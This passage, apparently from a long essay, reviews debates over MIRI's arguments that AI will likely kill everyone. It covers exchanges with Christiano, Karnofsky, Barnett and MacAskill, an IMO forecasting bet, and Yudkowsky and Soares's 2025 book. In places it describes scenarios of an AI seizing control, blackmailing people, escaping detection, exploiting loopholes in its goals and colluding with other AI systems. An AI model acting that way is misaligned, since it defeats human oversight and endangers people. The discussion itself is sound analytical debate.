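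Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples in which a particular approach fails because of the supposed difficulty, and that these did not have to be formal. He would accept a pattern drawn from many failures, but he knew of no such failures here, because existing plans break down for simpler reasons before a sharp left turn could matter. Apologising for the unfairness, he compared himself to a cryptographer trying to stop eavesdroppers from impersonating each party to a conversation, while a sceptic keeps insisting that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Someone, probably Wentworth, replied briefly that this was a good answer and mostly accepted it.

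Wentworth was surely right that a danger can be real before anyone can describe it well. But that defence is awkward for Soares, because if nobody has yet stated the central problem concretely, other researchers have a good excuse for not engaging with it.

### Imagined opponents

One commenter objected to the form of the July post and said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of "imaginary paraphrases". A critic who quotes an author can reason carefully about the text even with a mistaken general picture of that author. Without quotations, readers can't tell whether the critic is arguing with a real person or a stereotype.

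Soares had warned that he was probably misrepresenting people, and he praised all of them for trying. He admitted that he was putting less effort than he should into passing their ideological Turing tests, which means stating their views well enough that they would accept the statements as their own. He had shown drafts to a few of them but found that this delayed publication too much. Another commenter defended the choice, arguing that checking so many summaries would take too much effort and that people could correct mistakes in the comments. This commenter also asked whether anyone had actually felt misrepresented.

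Several people besides the one from the ELK project had corrected Soares. An author of a paper on truthful AI wrote that they had never offered truthfulness as a plan for solving the central problems, and quoted the paper to support this. Wentworth said that Soares had described his main work as something that had merely come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky. Stuart Armstrong, whose section did use real quotations, apologised for having "again failed to communicate" and said that Soares had focused on a minor part of his method. Someone else accused MIRI of misrepresenting Eric Drexler's proposal to replace one general AI with many narrow services.

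Despite these mistakes, Soares might be right that none of these plans deals with the turn. Some readers praised the post as a rare and serious attempt to engage with other people's research. But while MIRI's writers complain that critics misunderstand them, Soares also misunderstood several of his colleagues, even though he was trying to be fair.

### The discussion with Karnofsky

Later that year, Soares had a long discussion on Slack with one of his critics, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Soares had read drafts of Karnofsky's essays on AI risk and told him that they left out a key difficulty. Karnofsky then wrote a summary of the discussion, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which they revised until both were reasonably happy with how it described the difficulty and their disagreement.

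Soares and Karnofsky disagreed about what would happen if developers trained an AI to do research that makes a real difference, including alignment research. Soares thinks there are deep reasons why this would almost certainly produce a dangerous system unless somebody finds specific ways to prevent it. Karnofsky thinks this could happen but is much less likely under at least some training methods.

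A comment on Karnofsky's post restates part of Soares's reasoning. Good researchers who get stuck ask why they wanted a result and how else they could get what they want. Suppose an AI has learned this habit, and its makers ask it to work out how to build AI that accepts correction. If the task is impossible as they described it, the AI will look for another way to satisfy its own goal. That goal is only roughly the one its makers intended, and the AI is most likely to find loopholes where the two differ.

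The commenter gave this argument less weight than Soares did. They took Soares to believe that the slowest part of research is noticing that an idea is wrong and letting go of it, but they thought it was finding good ideas among a vast number of possible ones. If they are right, an AI could do useful research with less of the dangerous habit. The dispute about whether AI will kill everyone thus led to a question about how scientists make progress, which people can collect evidence on.

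One reader thought this might be the best public example they knew of two people tracing a disagreement to its source. The exchange suggests that a careful outsider can follow Soares's case, at least with a few months and Soares available to answer questions. The charge that Karnofsky had missed something important also looks milder in hindsight, because when Soares published his original notes as *Truth and Advantage*, he reported that Karnofsky considered the issue more or less separate from the point of his essay.

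### What MIRI used to argue

In June 2022, Soares said he would not be reassured if language models answered moral questions well, because he had never predicted that they would do badly. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he did not specify the levels, only hoping he would recognize them, so nobody else can say whether AI has passed them.

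In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the success of language models should have changed MIRI's view. He said MIRI used to describe two hard problems. The first was to specify what people value, in a form that a computer could use to judge any outcome about as well as an ordinary person, and the second was to make an AI care about that specification. Barnett thought GPT-4 represented good progress on the first, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values.

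He had plenty of evidence that MIRI once took the first problem seriously. In an early Yudkowsky essay, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

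MIRI's writers said this misread them. Soares recalled people arguing that of course an AI could work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky added a note to the essay about the genie. One reviewer of the dispute said that in it he implausibly denied that the essay was a parable about AI. Another reader took him to mean that the essay was only about how much information it takes to describe human values.

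Barnett replied that his critics were answering a claim he hadn't made. He also pointed to a page on Arbital, a website that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations, about the search for a function that could take a physical description of the universe and calculate how good that universe was. According to the page, every formal proposal for finding one had quickly failed as of 2017. If Yudkowsky wanted something far better than human judgement, Barnett argued, he was asking for more than humanity needs to survive. If human-level judgement would do, then in Barnett's view Yudkowsky had considered unsolved a problem that language models were now close to solving.

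A commenter who tried to state MIRI's view suggested a third reading. A language model's answers about what is good only roughly track what is good, and a powerful AI that tried to get the most favourable answers possible would find the cases where they are wrong. Similarly, a critic's ratings may be a good guide to ordinary films, but a studio that wrote ten million scripts and kept the one with the highest predicted rating might get a very strange film. On this view, specifying the goal and making the AI pursue it are parts of a single problem, which GPT-4 has done very little to solve.

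This is a good argument and may be what MIRI meant all along, but it doesn't show that Barnett misread the older texts. Those texts present specification as a serious difficulty, and he said he couldn't find a short, crisp definition of the problem anywhere in MIRI's work. The older texts also support MIRI on the other point. Its technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, says plainly that a system's makers must build it to pursue their intentions, not just make it clever enough to work them out.

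Misreading alone doesn't prove that a text is unclear. Barnett now opens his own post by stressing that he did not accuse MIRI of thinking AI wouldn't understand human values, and people misread him in just that way. Still, when well-informed people keep making the same mistake, that is some evidence of unclear writing. One reviewer complained that the repeated denials made the young Yudkowsky look like "a bad writer who attracted bad readers". The simpler explanation is that people learned one lesson from vivid stories about genies and brooms, and MIRI's writers later said they had meant another. That counts against the clarity of the case, though not against its truth.

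A year later, Barnett agreed with another user, Seth Herd, that his post had been important but "not well executed", and he blamed his own careless wording for much of the confusion. He then restated his point without relying on what MIRI had said. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to follow its instructions to the letter, with disastrous results, but that today's language models usually do what their users mean.

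## Whether the published argument supports near-certainty

Bensinger conceded in 2022 that a summary of MIRI's main conclusions was overdue. He wrote two in 2023 and was frank in both about how much they could prove.

### Ten reasons

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger says he used to send people to *AGI Ruin*, but that it is fairly long and focuses on open technical problems at the expense of the basics. Several of his ten points restate Yudkowsky's. His main addition is an account of the danger based only on plans, without reference to agents or self-awareness.

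Bensinger thinks that if someone picked a plan at random from all possible plans that would achieve some enormously ambitious aim, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Most plans that achieve something so hard also involve gathering resources and removing threats, and humans are both a resource and a threat. An AI's plans could therefore be lethal even if it didn't resent people or want anything in the way people do.

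Bensinger then claims that current methods will produce systems whose plans are more like these random ones than like those of a civilisation of human geniuses. His main reason is that human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain, which AI lacks. He doesn't think training on human writing supplies it, because a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model isn't a cloud. But he admits in a footnote that neither comparison describes machine learning well, and the argument depends heavily on this step. Developers choose the training tasks and which behaviour to reward, rather than drawing plans at random, and the optimists' case is largely that this narrows the range of plans enough to matter.

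He also appeals to ordinary engineering. Complicated software that has to be safe usually goes wrong in ways its makers didn't foresee, and they often work under time pressure. This is one of his better points, since a reader can accept it without any theory of superintelligence. It is a good reason to expect failures, but a weaker reason to expect one that kills everyone.

Bensinger says he wrote the list to summarise his own reasons and doesn't expect others to become "similarly confident" from a quick overview. He calls the situation extremely dire but not hopeless. He would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, so his pessimism depends partly on when he expects AGI to arrive. He says reasonable people can disagree a lot about that forecast.

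### Premises and a conclusion

The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a canonical source for the argument, preferably with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that people's real grounds were not a crisp deduction but "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". He built a deductive version anyway, to help organise discussion. It concerns AI with the basic mental equipment to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do:

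1. If such an AI understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake, it will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. It won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will scale early systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then, given premises 1 to 3, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
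5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

Bensinger presents premises 1 to 3 as "strong defaults" that hold unless somebody makes a breakthrough. He anticipates the objection that three strong defaults may not add up to "very likely". If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only about 73%. He answers that he could switch to a probabilistic argument, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation keeps the argument valid, but the three premises then need stronger support.

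Bensinger links to a great deal of supporting material, but he knows of no good resource that fully captures MIRI's reasons for expecting such an AI to pursue goals. He also says that MIRI has never written a canonical account of why early systems would be so powerful, or a central argument for premise 5. On alignment, he quotes Soares, whose main reason for thinking it difficult is "my experience from actually working on these problems". Christiano objects to much the same reasoning from Yudkowsky. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that society has spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. If Christiano is right, MIRI's failure to solve alignment is weak evidence about how hard it is.

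Bensinger released this version without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it, so Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) had a point when they complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there was "no standard argument to respond to". But they overstated it, because anyone can say which of Bensinger's five premises they think is false.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right

How confident a long argument can make us depends on which outcome requires many things to happen together. Here are two invented examples. Suppose that doom requires ten independent steps and that each is 95% likely:

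0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Someone who is nearly sure of every step should still give humanity a 40% chance. Now suppose that survival requires people to overcome five independent obstacles, with an even chance at each:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

Someone who thinks every obstacle is a coin toss should be about 97% sure of doom.

MIRI's writers think survival requires many things to go right. Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck, who listened to Yudkowsky's long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Rabuck noticed that Patel treated extinction as the end of a chain that could break at any link, while Yudkowsky treated survival that way. Many critics share Patel's view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book relies on a series of improbable steps, since its AI has to build weapons, blackmail people and escape detection. Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *More reactions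 to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the AI in the story tries several routes and keeps backups, so one failure wouldn't prevent extinction.

Christiano argues that there are also many ways things could go well. He says that people trying to solve alignment certainly exist, whereas AI systems trying to cause trouble will exist only if those people have already failed at much of that work. He also thinks that some of Yudkowsky's own claims need several things to be true at once. For example, to dismiss using AI systems to check one another, Yudkowsky has to show both that the systems would cooperate against us and that developers couldn't train them to expose one another's mistakes.

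The calculation for survival also assumes that the obstacles are independent. If all five depended on a single unknown, such as whether training usually instils roughly the intended goals, people would overcome all of them or none, and the chance of survival would be 50%. Bensinger grants that the structure of the argument isn't decisive, because NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right. But it does show how someone could reasonably become very pessimistic without being certain of any particular story.

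In a conversation that Bensinger reproduces, Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky whether he should lower his estimate of the risk, since other researchers might be right and most of their views imply much less risk. Englander understood why uncertainty wouldn't help someone who already accepted Yudkowsky's view, because a person who doesn't understand rockets shouldn't expect theirs to land safely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can make a flying machine work by recruiting more optimists. He argued that even a doomed world contains people who say that all is well, so anyone who defers to them could never notice real doom.

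Yudkowsky is right that we learn little from the mere existence of optimists. We may learn more from their reasons, which his reply doesn't address. Suppose, again for illustration, that his model implies a 99% chance of doom and a rival model implies 20%. Someone who is 80% confident in his model and 20% confident in the rival should put the chance of doom at about 83%. To reach 95%, they would have to be about 95% confident in his model. Near-certainty therefore requires strong grounds for rejecting the alternatives as well as good arguments for doom.

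### Confidence that outruns explanation

Christiano thinks that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. Overall, he thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations and argues for them fairly clearly, but makes assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". For instance, Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the further claim, which he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates with it, that nobody can learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand. He also doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for the people who disagree with him.

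A supportive commenter, evidently Ngo because he mentions "my debate with him", took this further. Yudkowsky had often told Ngo that he found it hard to explain his central ideas. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky wouldn't find it so hard if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence. Ngo sympathised with Yudkowsky for having to argue with people who were bad at following him, but thought the lack of detail was now the bigger problem.

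Another commenter asked why an expert couldn't have correct intuitions before being able to explain them. Outsiders may reasonably demand an explanation, but an expert's own confidence should depend on being right, and persuading people is a different skill. Ngo agreed that it was a judgement call and gave three considerations that inform his own:

- An expert should find it much easier to explain an idea to other experts than to the public.
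- Explaining an idea to other experts should be much easier than persuading them of it.
- An intuition is much more likely to be correct if its owner has a clear sense of what evidence would strengthen it.

He thought Yudkowsky did poorly on all three, especially the last. In their debate, he had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions instead of explanations after the fact, and Yudkowsky had seemed confused that he cared.

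Christiano also asked for predictions, arguing that if the last twenty years have given Yudkowsky a lot of evidence for his way of thinking, he should be able to forecast some things better than people who think differently. Christiano offered to make predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose. He allowed that intuition can instead come from working through arguments, as a mathematician may sense that a theorem is true after proving many like it. But he said that when two such mathematicians disagree, they have to settle the matter by proof.

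In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), Jan Kulveit defends intuition by comparing it to part of the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo searches through sequences of possible moves, which anyone can read, but it also uses a neural network to estimate how promising a position is. Those estimates depend on a vast number of past games that nobody could summarise. Human grandmasters are similar. If they had to play only the moves they could best justify, they would play worse, and they might start inventing justifications for moves they had chosen on other grounds. Kulveit thinks Christiano and Yudkowsky differ partly in "taste" of this kind. A newcomer is like a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position, except that Christiano and Yudkowsky can't settle their disagreement by playing each other.

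Kulveit's remedy is to say what experience an intuition comes from and how often it has been right. That helps Go players, who have seen thousands of games finish, but nobody has seen how the arrival of superintelligence turns out. Yudkowsky may well have sound intuitions about how research plans fail, but it is hard to see what experience could have taught him to tell a 99% chance of extinction from a 60% one.

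### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree in advance about one forecast, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They discussed it in November 2021, and Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The AI had to exist before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 and be able to earn a gold medal there under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, which he would identify by a fixed rule.

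In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which was much harder. OpenAI's researchers tested their model in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to a statement Willison reproduces in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. A commenter reports that the betting market on the question resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

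Both men had thought an AI gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained one bit of credit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he gave to failure was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. On a simple reckoning, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. One commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 more sensible, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that a small update would be reasonable.

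The result bears somewhat on the case for doom. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%, and MIRI's writers expect sudden gains. But he also said it would reveal little about the deep nature of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people compete. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) treats the result as weak evidence even about mathematical ability, since the five problems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. A medal also can't show whether an AI's goals match its makers'.

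Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything better to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but if he lost, he might not have to pay until shortly before the world ended.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

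Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis in full: everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that anyone will build it this way.

Will MacAskill criticised the book in a short review on Twitter, and Bensinger answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bensinger says the case doesn't rest on the comparison with evolution. Without using that comparison, he argues that training an AI for success produces a tangle of drives that happen to balance out in the training environment. Today's models, he says, show signs of such a tangle, and developers patch the symptoms without understanding the causes.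 This is easier to check than a claim about prehistory, because researchers can study the models. Concluding that strange drives would be lethal still requires a further argument.

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align a slightly stronger one. Bensinger replies that gradual growth doesn't remove the dangerous step. He compares it to a ruler giving a general one new soldier a day. Eventually the general could stage a coup, and the general's earlier loyalty is poor evidence of what will happen then. He adds that AI stalls at around human level in the book's disaster story, so Yudkowsky and Soares aren't relying on a sudden leap.

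Drawing on a conversation with a MIRI colleague and his own views, Bensinger argues that AI assistants would be stumped, work against us, be confidently wrong, or visibly lead nowhere. On this view, an AI too dim to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably also too dim to do the research. That is a serious worry, but Bensinger presents it as "my basic guess". Near-certainty is unjustified if such help has even a one-in-five chance of working, and he offers little to rule out that chance.

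They also disagree about whether a misaligned AI must cause a catastrophe. MacAskill suggests that a cautious AI might prefer a deal with humans to the risks of a takeover. Bensinger answers that taking control is sometimes safer, for example if humans might otherwise build a more reckless rival. He adds that an AI strong enough to take over would have no reason to keep its promises. The second objection seems stronger, because the deal would have to hold even when humans could no longer enforce it.

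MacAskill replied that none of this supported the book's level of confidence. Bensinger had insisted that MIRI considers present research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it would remain insufficient, even with extra time and help from AI. One commenter asked in return why anyone should be confident that the research *will* suffice. Doubt about the research is a good reason not to build superintelligence, but it doesn't justify near-certainty of disaster, because the research could still suffice.

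MacAskill also said that Bensinger had misunderstood him in describing him as more or less calling on governments to sit back and as opposing government monitoring of computing power. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, though he counts anything up to 40% as compatible with his general outlook. He favours many measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, told Bensinger that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "plan Y guarantees that this will be fine". Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident in his reading of MacAskill, but thought that MacAskill had been cagey and could easily have prevented the mistake.

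Mowshowitz agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident but thinks they took care not to rely on it. This comes close to defending the book on the grounds that it argues for the claim in its title, not for being more than 90% sure of it. People can argue for a conclusion without saying how sure everyone should be, but Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that everyone *will* die, and a reader who ends up at 40% has rejected that claim. Shlegeris made a similar point to Bensinger, saying that much weaker claims would justify most of what MIRI wants, but that the authors chose to emphasise one that, in his view, they fail to justify.

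Bensinger accepted that critics may reasonably attack the stronger claim, but he wanted them to stress the points of agreement too. He had told Shlegeris earlier that agreement on those points matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or something worse. In his reply to MacAskill, he had compared a 10% risk to loading your family onto a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The comparison is persuasive, and it means much of MIRI's practical case survives without near-certainty. The probability still affects strategy, because smaller measures may save the world at MacAskill's odds but are a waste of time if nothing short of a global halt has any real chance of working.

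### Whether critics have engaged

Several reviewers addressed the book's substance, and not everyone at MIRI denies this. Clara Collier complained in *More Was Possible* of "premises that aren't fully explained", and Peter Wildeford called the book's central claims overconfident. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Collier's review had disappointed him, but that Scott Alexander and Wildeford had done "a reasonable job" of probing the disagreements.

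Bensinger was harsher in 2026 about Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accusing him of opening his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with "easily-checked falsehoods about the MIRI argument" and of not naming MIRI, which made the claims harder for readers to check. In the same discussion, Bensinger said he had deliberately worded his own summary of views held around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy to bring out the flaws in those views, and he apologised to anyone it had confused.
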